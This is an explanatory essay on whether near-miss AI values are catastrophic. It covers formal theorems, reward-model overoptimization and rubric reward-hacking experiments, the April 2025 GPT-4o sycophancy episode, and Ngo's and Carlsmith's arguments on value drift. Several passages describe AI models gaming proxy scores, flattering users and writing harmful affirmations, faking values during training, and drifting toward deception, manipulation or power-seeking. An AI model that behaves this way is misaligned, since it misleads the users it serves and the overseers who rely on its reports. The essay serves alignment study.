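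### Values with nothing left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern goals that omit something humans value, so they apply most directly to an AI like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider subtler errors. They suppose that training guarantees a definite similarity between an AI's values and human ones, and ask whether the AI's values could still be disastrous. They call an AI's values catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's optimizing power grows without limit. The definition is strict because this must happen whichever method of optimization the AI uses.

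In one version, the AI cares about every attribute that people care about and always wants more of each, but may trade them off at different rates than people do. Such an AI ends up on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. The frontier may still include very bad states. Cross and colleagues prove that training could fail to rule out an AI that settles on the frontier state people like least. In their example, an AI running a restaurant wants to serve more meals and satisfy more customers, but it might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

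This does not show that slightly wrong rates are dangerous. The guarantee puts no limit on how different the AI's rates may be, so it covers weights of 99/1 as well as 55/45. Small errors in the rates can change the agent's choice drastically, but the loss may still be small. If true value is x + y and the agent maximizes x + 1.01y, it will spend the whole budget on y, and people will lose nothing because they value the two goods equally.

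Another version of the guarantee limits how often the AI's valuation differs from the human one over a finite set of states. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches.

| State of the switches | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

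The AI values three of the four states correctly, but it will still cause a crash. Suppose the four states start out equally likely, and the AI shifts probability toward the states it values by multiplying each state's weight by e^(kg), where g is the AI's value for the state and k is its optimizing power. Expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to about 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and an error about one of them would be enough to cause a crash.

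More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong state can let catastrophic values through. A test can tolerate more errors if many states are perfect. Suppose people give the top value to 200 states out of 1,000 and distinguish at least three levels of value. Catastrophic values must then be wrong about at least 201 states, because an AI that still gave the top value to one perfect state might settle there. Whether small errors are fatal therefore depends partly on how many outcomes people would be completely happy with. Passing such a test still doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an AI that rated both a perfect state and a crash at 1 could choose the crash.

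The result is worse for a world that varies continuously. Suppose the AI's values are guaranteed to differ from human values by more than some tolerance in only a tiny fraction of cases. However small the tolerance and the fraction, some values that meet this guarantee are catastrophic. The proof starts with human values and adds a very narrow spike at the worst state, so that the AI rates that state highest. The spike is so narrow that a test based on random samples could easily miss it, but a powerful enough optimizer will find it.

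Cross and colleagues concede that this construction is "not particularly natural". Their theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not how often training would produce them. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the values an AI might learn. An obvious choice, a distribution that favours simple functions as machine learning seems to do, doesn't settle the probability of catastrophe, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. By choosing a suitable language, one can make that probability as large or as small as one likes.

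One proposal is to build AIs that optimize less, because wrong values that could be fatal in a maximizer can be nearly harmless in a weaker optimizer. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If one option in a billion is a disaster with a spuriously high score, a maximizer that searches them all will choose it. A quantilizer that draws evenly from the top 1% has only a one in ten million chance of choosing it.

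### When a means becomes an end

An AI may be unlikely to learn a narrow spike at the worst possible state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an error that arises in a more ordinary way, from mistaking a means for an end. For example, Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables has made this mistake.

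Their model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is -1 per step, and then a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 1,000 and the agent takes 1,000 steps on average to leave the common state. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle averages a reward of about 1 per step.

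Now suppose the agent's learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 50 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent there on its way to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step, while going round earns only about 1. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

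Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also show how an AI could acquire the confusion. A common training method infers a reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, on the assumption that people choose whatever is better at the time. If people also consider where the behaviour is leading, the method can treat a promising state as good in itself.

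The result requires an environment where the agent can reach the real goal only occasionally, and where the intermediate state is bad in itself but easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues expect many realistic environments to have these features, but they have proved the theorem only for the three-state example.

### What it means to ask how fragile value is

Katja Grace has questioned how well Yudkowsky's examples represent what training would do. They resemble the mistakes of someone who writes a description of a good life and forgets a line. Leaving consciousness out of a description of value is like leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face, and nobody today would try to specify a face by writing a description. A machine-learning system learns from many examples, and what it learns is imperfect but usually still very much like a face. Grace expects learned values to be closer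 to human ones than written values would be, and therefore to preserve more of what people care about.

The formal models support her only in part. Learning from examples reduces the average error, but Cross and colleagues' spike leaves that average almost unchanged. An optimizer searches for the highest-scoring outcomes, where large errors in the AI's favour are likely to be concentrated. When a system generates a typical face, the result can look right even if the image it would score highest does not look like a face at all.

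Grace also objects that an imperfect AI might become a large part of the world gradually, and people could keep correcting it as it did. The outcome would then depend on whether the corrections keep pace with the AI's growing influence. She points out that companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and that laws and social pressure push back against them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's arrangement, in which the proxy is changed repeatedly, has much the same structure, and it fails when the robot changes the world too quickly.

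One response to Grace is that she and her critics were often arguing about different claims. Fragility is how much the final outcome changes when an AI's motives change slightly. This depends on which changes you consider and on how the AI turns its motives into outcomes. Someone who imagines a single maximizer with total control may call value fragile, while someone who imagines many AIs under constant correction may disagree, even if both have the same error in mind. According to the same response, Yudkowsky's thesis also has a gap. It does not follow that the future is worth almost nothing just because nobody has optimized it for human values. The argument also needs the premise that a decent world for people takes resources, and that most other goals would be better served by using those resources differently.

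A critic of that response wanted to leave the AI's workings out of the definition and ask which measure of distance makes values fragile. Two ideas that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, so "slightly different" means nothing until someone chooses a measure. If the measure is the largest error over all reachable outcomes, and that error is e, the loss is at most 2e and value is not fragile. Value can be completely fragile if the measure is the average error over a sample.

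The table sets out the conditions under which the models predict each result.

| Result for people | Conditions | Example or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | The score is within a small amount e of true value for every reachable outcome | Loss of at most 2e |
| Small loss | Slightly wrong weights on two goods that are worth more together | 49.75 out of 50 |
| Small loss | Score and true value are normal, with a correlation of 0.9 at every distance from the mean | 4.4 out of 4.9 |
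| No gain | The agent selects very hard, and errors are independent of true value with a much heavier tail | True value returns to the average of all options (Kwa and colleagues) |
| Worse than doing nothing | Maximizing the score drives an omitted attribute to its floor, and any world with it at its floor is worse than today's | Happiness and beauty fall from a total of 6 to 4.25 (Neth) |
| Ruin | The goal omits something without which the rest is worthless | 0 out of 50 |
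| Ruin | A worthless substitute scores higher for the same resources | 0 out of 100 |
| Ruin | An omitted attribute can fall far enough, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it | Utility falls below any chosen level (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) |
| Ruin | The AI rates the worst state highest and has the power to reach it | The railway crash (Cross and colleagues) |
| Ruin | The AI values a costly means for its own sake, can stay there easily and can reach the real goal only rarely | −1 per step, the lowest possible (Marklund and colleagues) |

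## Experiments and products that optimized a learned stand-in for human judgement

A network that learns human judgements from examples makes errors that nobody chose, unlike a formal model, where the researcher picks the error to study. Only experiments can show how much harm those errors do once another system optimizes for the network's output.

The usual learned stand-in for human judgement is a network called a reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the network to give the preferred answer the higher score. After many thousands of these choices, it can score answers that no person has read. Developers then train a second network, the one that will talk to users, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are a small-scale example of near-miss values.

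### Where the true score starts to fall

Researchers had often seen answers get worse while a reward model's score kept rising, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized answers for a proxy's score and scored them with the gold model.

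They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average gold score R starts at 0 and follows one of two curves:

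- For best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data. A larger α means a larger initial gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears entirely at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

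The researchers chose the first formula after searching up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still predicted the gold score well when they searched 60,000. But d grows slowly with n, so this larger search only raised d from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. For example, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the highest gold score rises from about 1.4 to 1.8, and the model can move much further from its starting point before the score starts to drop. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

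A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger model's gold score started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about near-miss values, since one might expect a more capable optimizer to find the flaws faster. But they compared only two sizes, and both models were far too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose.

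Regressional Goodhart alone would only have slowed the rise in the gold score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. Their curves resemble those that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived for goals that omit something.

These curves describe averages over many questions, and individual questions are much messier. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers as the search widened:

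| Answers searched | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled in search of fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher, so it was imperfect too. The experiment therefore measured how much a small network's scores differed from a large one's, not from people's judgements. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human raters also make errors when they prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want.

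This result is mixed evidence for value fragility. Moderate optimization for a slightly wrong score improved the answers, and only further optimization made them worse. Taken literally, the formulas predict unlimited loss as d grows, but nobody has tested them at very large values of d. Best-of-n selection is also limited because it can only return an answer that the original model might have written.

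### Current methods and stronger judges

Later methods show much the same pattern. Some developers now skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods surprisingly well, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the gold score.

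Another recent method scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to mark its answers. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, marked the same answers to a separate set of medical questions.

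Both markers' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger marker's score then fell from a peak of 31% to about 28%, while the weaker marker's score rose to 72%. The fall was much steeper on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%. The training score did not reveal this decline, because it averaged 95% or more late in both runs. The trained model had drifted toward answers that followed similar templates. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary and so earns credit for being "well-organized", whatever the answer contains.

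A second marker could also have faults, so a gap between two markers does not show which is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies. At each checkpoint, the panel checked the criteria that the training marker had just begun to credit, and a credit counted as an error only if all three models rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the training marker, the share of new credits that were errors rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

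Most of these errors are false matches. The marker gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, hinted at a claim without making it, or were merely on the right topic. A stronger marker, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistake but about a seventh as many. Its share of errors in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. Better markers therefore make far fewer of these errors, and a fixed error rate is much less worrying than one that climbs with training.

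A stronger marker doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger marker, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers, while judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The evidence that the rubrics caused this is only correlational, but the pattern matches what the formal models predict for an omission.

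The damage was partial, at least over the length of these runs. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, though it was still better than before training. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this loss, so the damage depends largely on whether developers can find the peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues found one way to detect, without a stronger judge, when training stops improving the answers. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how probable those answers were under the same model with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed while training was improving the answers. With the weak marker, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, even though the training score was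 still climbing.

Developers can also make the proxy harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. On science questions, this cut the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that makes training rely less on the proxy's score where it seems untrustworthy. The proxy scored the resulting model slightly lower than a conventionally trained one (0.549 against 0.564), but an independent judge scored it higher (0.317 against 0.271). Part of the conventional model's higher proxy score therefore came from exploiting the proxy.

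Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on fresh human judgements as the model changes. If the 2022 formula holds in every round, dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes research in which retraining slowed the decline, but with diminishing gains.

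Collecting more judgements at the start also improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They argue that M comparisons contain limited information about which answers are best, so the highest gold score a model can reach grows roughly as √(log M). By that formula, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula fits their data closely over that range, although log M fits about equally well for the smallest proxy. They also recommend letting a model move further from its starting point as the data grow, in line with log M.

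Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements and did not train the language model itself. They also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. The slow growth they found applies to comparisons chosen without regard to quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the very best answers matters, rather than its average accuracy. If so, a developer might do better to collect judgements of those answers.

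### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a flawed proxy's effects to the public in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

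OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably added to the flattery, in OpenAI's view, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

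In the terms of the thought experiments, this is a wrong weight. An assistant should care somewhat whether people like its answers, and a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, but the update gave users' approval too much influence compared with everything else. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had also "focused too much on short-term feedback". People press the button right after an answer, before they can know whether the advice was any good.

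The tests before launch missed the problem. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But a trial of this kind counts thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it partly measured what the new signal had rewarded, and a flaw in that signal could easily show up as success. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched, which it later called "the wrong call".

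The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

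A slight error in the balance of a model's goals made it noticeably worse, and standard tests failed to catch this, which is a small-scale example of what the near-miss argument predicts. Correction was effective because people noticed within days and OpenAI still had the older model. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to prevent its replacement. The episode is weaker evidence about optimization pressure, because OpenAI published no measurements of how flattery grew during training and no experiment separating the effects of the different changes. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

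### Strange dogs and ordinary faces

Image networks show more vividly how optimizing a score differs from imitating examples. A network that classifies photographs contains units that respond strongly to particular things, such as dogs or faces. To find what most activates a "dog" unit, researchers start from random pixels and keep adjusting them to increase the unit's activity. Although the unit detects dogs well in ordinary photographs, the finished image rarely looks like a dog. It may be a tangle of eyes and snouts, or something close to coloured static, yet the unit responds to it more strongly than to photographs of real dogs.

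Other networks generate pictures of faces. In one common design, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from photographs of real people. The two train against each other until the generator's faces are convincing. Given new random numbers, the trained generator produces a sample, which is a face much like those in the photographs.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses face generators as evidence against value fragility. Trained networks rarely leave out a nose, the kind of omission she objects to in Yudkowsky's examples. She shows eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, not chosen for quality, and says almost none of the site's faces have anything obviously wrong with them, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as these networks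 learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

She allows for one large exception, an AI that understands it is in training and fakes the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything. Otherwise, she expects the gap between learned and human values to be small and to shrink with more data. She says she cannot describe a difference in values small enough to survive training and yet disastrous. The formal models suggest a candidate, a worthless substitute that scores 1% too high, but they do not show that training would produce it.

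Critics replied that an AI searching for the world that scores highest on its idea of happiness is like someone using a network to find the most face-like image possible. They argued that the image will look more like the tangle of snouts than a portrait.

Grace's defenders pointed out that setting all of a generator's random inputs to zero produces its most probable face, and that this face looks ordinary. But the most probable thing is not usually the best thing. The most probable essay, for example, might be one word repeated over and over, which is no use to someone who wants to write an excellent one. The discriminator judges how real a face looks, so it is a better analogy for an AI's values than the generator is. One critic predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator went on training against it, the faces would turn strange.

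The reward-model experiments come close to testing that prediction, with text in place of faces. Gao and colleagues froze a reward model and kept optimizing against it, and the answers improved before they got worse. Their work also places the two uses of image networks on a single scale, since best-of-n selection is plain sampling when n = 1 and gets closer to maximizing as n grows. Grace's faces are evidence about the sampling end of the scale, and the strange dogs are evidence about the maximizing end. The language-model experiments cover part of the range in between, where optimizing against a slightly wrong reward model helps at first and then does harm.

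An AI might never look for the option its values rate highest, even if that option is strange. People manage to recognize faces even though a search for the image that most excites the face-recognizing cells in a human brain would probably produce something grotesque. They also use their idea of friendship to judge the people they meet, rather than searching for whatever would stimulate that idea most strongly. An AI that used its values in the same way, to judge plans it had reached by ordinary means, might do little harm even if the option its values rated highest were badly flawed.

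Faces are also unusually easy for people to judge. Almost anyone can tell at a glance that a face is wrong, so developers can find and correct a generator's failures. People judge plans, institutions and possible futures much less reliably, and some that look wonderful would turn out badly. An AI could learn these judgements faithfully and inherit their mistakes, as GPT-4o did when it learned from users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

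## Whether reflection carries nearly human values away from ours

An AI that inherits people's mistakes may later reflect on them. Reflection could correct the mistakes, or it could lead the AI, one reasonable step at a time, from nearly right values to values that people would reject.

### How two rules become one principle

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how such steps might happen. He starts from the history of science, where a new theory often keeps an older one as a special case, as relativity did with Newton's mechanics. He thinks a broad new value can absorb an agent's older ones in a similar way.

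Suppose an assistant has two values, "do not lie" and "be kind", which rarely conflict. Then a widow asks it whether her husband suffered before he died. He did, and she has no other way of finding out. The assistant can be kind only by lying, and it has no rule for ranking the two values.

It looks for a principle that would explain both kindness and honesty, and considers "leave people as happy as possible". This principle accounts for kindness directly, and for most honesty because people who discover a lie are usually hurt by it. It also settles the widow's case in favor of lying, since a lie would leave her happier.

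The assistant then has to compare the principle with judgements it already holds. Nearly all of them fit, but the principle recommends inventing a friend for a lonely person who would be content and never learn the truth, which the assistant refuses to do. The assistant can reject the principle or revise its judgement. If it revises the judgement, honesty remains only as a rule of thumb, worth following when it makes people happier.

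A different principle, "help people run their own lives", would also cover both values, but it would settle the hard cases differently.

| Case | The two original values | "Leave people as happy as possible" | "Help people run their own lives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend asks whether a doomed business plan will work | Tell him gently | Tell him, because losing his savings would hurt more | Tell him, so that he can decide |
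| The widow asks whether her husband suffered | No clear answer | Lie | Tell her |
| A lonely person would be content with an invented friend | Refuse to deceive | Deceive | Refuse to deceive |

Both principles lead to the same conclusion about the business plan and many ordinary cases like it, so the assistant's everyday behaviour would not show which one it had adopted, if either.

Ngo describes the choice as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals one already has. In a made-up example, the assistant chooses the option with the lower total penalty, where each rule, principle or exception adds 1 point for complexity and each abandoned judgement adds c points. Keeping the two rules with ten exceptions gives a penalty of 12. Adopting one principle that overturns four judgements gives 1 + 4c, so the assistant switches if c is below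 2.75. If new situations raise the number of exceptions to 40, it switches if c is below 10.25. But if it gives complexity less weight, at 0.1 points per rule, principle or exception, then with ten exceptions it switches only if c is below 0.275.

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. He thinks it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. In milder cases, someone might extend concern for family and neighbours to a much wider circle, or combine many separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist.

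He expects training to give an AI a mixture of values. Users will approve of some, such as obedience and honesty, and will welcome others only in some settings, such as curiosity or a wish for more tools. They will dislike a few but reward them by mistake, such as the AI's wish to appear trustworthy whether or not it is. Early on, the better values keep the worse ones in check, and the AI's behaviour is broadly acceptable. Systematization can upset this balance. An AI that values emotional connection with people and also wants to appear trustworthy might come to treat both as parts of a broader aim, gaining influence over people. Curiosity, a wish for tools and a habit of stockpiling might become an aim of gaining power. Systematization can also improve an AI's values. An AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might arrive at general benevolence.

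Training could drive the process without conscious reasoning by the AI. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, changes values slowly and so favours conservatism. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions that apply widely. Researchers usually attribute grokking to this tendency. In grokking, a network whose training error has stopped falling suddenly gets much better at new examples after more training. Alternatively, an AI might reason about a conflict between its values, and further training might then build the conclusion into its parameters. When Ngo wrote, he knew of no AI that had systematized even its beliefs in the high-level way that scientists do.

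He also expects the change to be hard to detect. A politician may promise to govern well but think seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. Similarly, an AI might systematize its values only when it reaches an unfamiliar situation, after it has passed every test. If it understood its position, it could keep behaving well, but now as a means to another goal.

Ngo also gives reasons to doubt the most extreme outcomes. An AI that came to want to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape would have given up almost everything it once cared about, and its earlier self would have found the new goal repugnant. Ngo thinks early human-level AIs may be more conservative than people, because they have more capacity and data and so can maintain complicated values. The simplest values also may not be the strangest, because an AI understands the world through concepts at many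 scales and may find "human flourishing" nearly as simple as a goal about molecules.

He also describes an opposing process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, an AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its further training. A hidden goal that rarely affected an AI's behaviour might disappear in the same way, leaving the human values it had been imitating.

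### Why a tidy principle should win

It is not obvious why the assistant should have given up its judgement about the lonely person for a simpler principle. One critic of Ngo's account observed that having no values at all would be simplest. A wish for simple values is one wish among many, and it has to outweigh the particular values it would replace. The more it would change them, the stronger it has to be.

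The critic had another explanation for why people's values seem to get broader. Someone who loves two friends, Alice and Bob, may work on national policy partly for their sake. At that scale it is easier to think about the economy than about two individuals, so he aims to improve the economy as a convenient stand-in for helping them. Over the years he may forget why he chose that aim and start to care about the economy for itself, but an agent that kept track of its reasons would not. On this view, systematization comes more from forgetting than from reflection, and a careful AI would be less prone to it than people are.

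Evidence about people also suggests that the drive is far from universal. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people in twelve groups stories about harmless acts that break a taboo, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, tolerated the man's act. They often felt disgust but overruled it, on the principle that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. Working-class adults a few blocks away often paused or stared when Haidt asked them why the act was wrong. They were sure of their judgement and saw no need for a principle behind it. Ngo himself notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and warns against assuming that AIs will treat their values as people treat morality.

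He answers the question of motive by arguing that unsystematic values often leave cases undecided. "Do not lie" doesn't determine whether a misleading silence is a lie. An agent that wants its values to guide it in many kinds of situations has a reason to develop them, even if it doesn't particularly value simplicity. As its understanding improves, some of its old concepts may also stop making sense. Before Darwin, people could see that animals suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed up with theology. Evolutionary theory changed that idea as well as adding to it.

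The assistant might still settle conflicts one at a time. It could decide that comfort outweighs candour when a bereaved person asks about suffering that nobody can now prevent, and otherwise leave both values unchanged. Expertise often develops this way. Chess beginners learn a fixed value for each piece, and as they improve they learn which pieces work well together and many exceptions. But chess players can check their judgment against the results of their games, while the assistant will have no such result to check whether it was right to comfort the bereaved person.

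Judgements about single cases can also contradict one another. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push a man in front of the trolley to save the same five. They may also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. Unless something else separates the two cases, they must reject one of these judgements. Giving each value a numerical weight would always produce an answer, but the answers would depend on the exact weights. Conflicts make up a small share of all cases, so an AI's training might provide little evidence about what the weights should be.

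Settling cases one at a time therefore works best when new cases resemble old ones, or when people can judge the ones that don't. An AI acting alone in unfamiliar situations has the strongest reason to look for a general principle, and people are least likely to notice its mistakes there.

### Schmonesty and schmilosophy

Whatever method the AI uses, it has to extend human concepts to cases people have never considered. In an essay published after he joined Anthropic, again speaking only for himself, Carlsmith treats this as the main reason philosophy matters for alignment. Philosophers test a definition against unusual examples, then adjust either the definition or their intuitions until the two fit. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, at least in ethics. Two people with the same moral education might disagree about medical experiments on pigs without either being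 mistaken. If so, an AI has to extend people's concepts as people would, and getting it to do that may be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

He imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman method of extending it, "schmilosophy". For example, schmonesty might permit a misleading statement if the listener could easily check it, and schmilosophy might give a little more weight to simplicity than people do. The two errors are hard to separate in practice. When two philosophers disagree about an odd case, it is often unclear whether they started with different concepts or developed the same one differently.

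Carlsmith does not think such an AI has to be dangerous. Two people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly can both be honest whenever it matters. The AI's concept and method together only have to produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets, at the level of optimization it applies. He expects this to be easier if the AI treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour rather than trying to be as honest as possible.

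Many philosophical errors also do little harm. Somebody who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. But the features that make the question difficult also make the pattern less like the living things he cares about, so a wrong answer matters less. People make mistakes about honesty and personhood all the time, and some of those mistakes are harmful but not permanent.

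The difference matters least for plain rogue acts, such as an AI killing everyone, copying itself to outside computers or lying about its motives. An AI could recognize that these acts are unwanted without any subtle philosophy, and schmonesty forbids them as clearly as honesty does.

Manipulation is his main example of the opposite. Suppose an AI adviser can predict how a listener will respond to every possible wording of its advice. When it chooses the words, it unavoidably chooses the response too. Ordinary ideas about manipulation developed among people who could not predict each other nearly so well, and they don't determine which choices would be acceptable. An AI with a slightly different concept of manipulation could steer people for years while sincerely believing that it was persuading them honestly. People might be unable to check, because the steering would affect the opinions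 they used to judge it.

Carlsmith proposes postponing most of the delicate questions. Developers would first build AIs that avoid the obvious rogue acts, then use them to work out how to make later AIs reason more like humans, or to give people better ways of deciding such questions themselves. Policy on settling space could wait, but questions about manipulation can't, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the people they work with.

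He expects a superintelligence to know how people would extend their concepts, so the difficulty is getting it to extend them the same way. Training for this is awkward because researchers can score an AI's forecasts against events, but people may come to agree about an ethical question and still be wrong.

His distinction between manipulation and plain rogue acts assumes that an AI that can easily recognize a lie will also keep caring about honesty. But in a footnote he allows that an AI committed to honesty might decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begin to deceive people. The assistant that adopted "leave people as happy as possible" did this. A near-miss AI could therefore commit an obvious wrong without misclassifying it.

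### Whether other people's best worlds are any better

People reflect too, and they have different starting points, so the argument from value fragility may apply to them as well as to AIs. Carlsmith presses this point in *An even deeper atheism*, where "atheism" means distrusting every mind except one's own, at least with great power.

A hedonist thinks that only pleasure matters, and a preference theorist thinks that what matters is people getting what they want. Two friends who hold these views could give to the same charities, keep their promises and nurse each other through illness, because in ordinary life people mostly want what they enjoy. But if each designed a universe, the hedonist would fill it with minds in constant bliss that want only for the bliss to continue, while the preference theorist would fill it with ambitious minds that succeed at every project, including many gruelling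 ones.

Suppose a universe of blissful minds scores 100 for pleasure and 1 for wants satisfied, and a universe of ambitious minds scores 10 for pleasure and 100 for wants satisfied. The preference theorist then considers the hedonist's universe 1% as good as the best possible one, and the hedonist considers the preference theorist's universe 10% as good. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who hardly ever disagree in practice could each consider the other's ideal nearly worthless.

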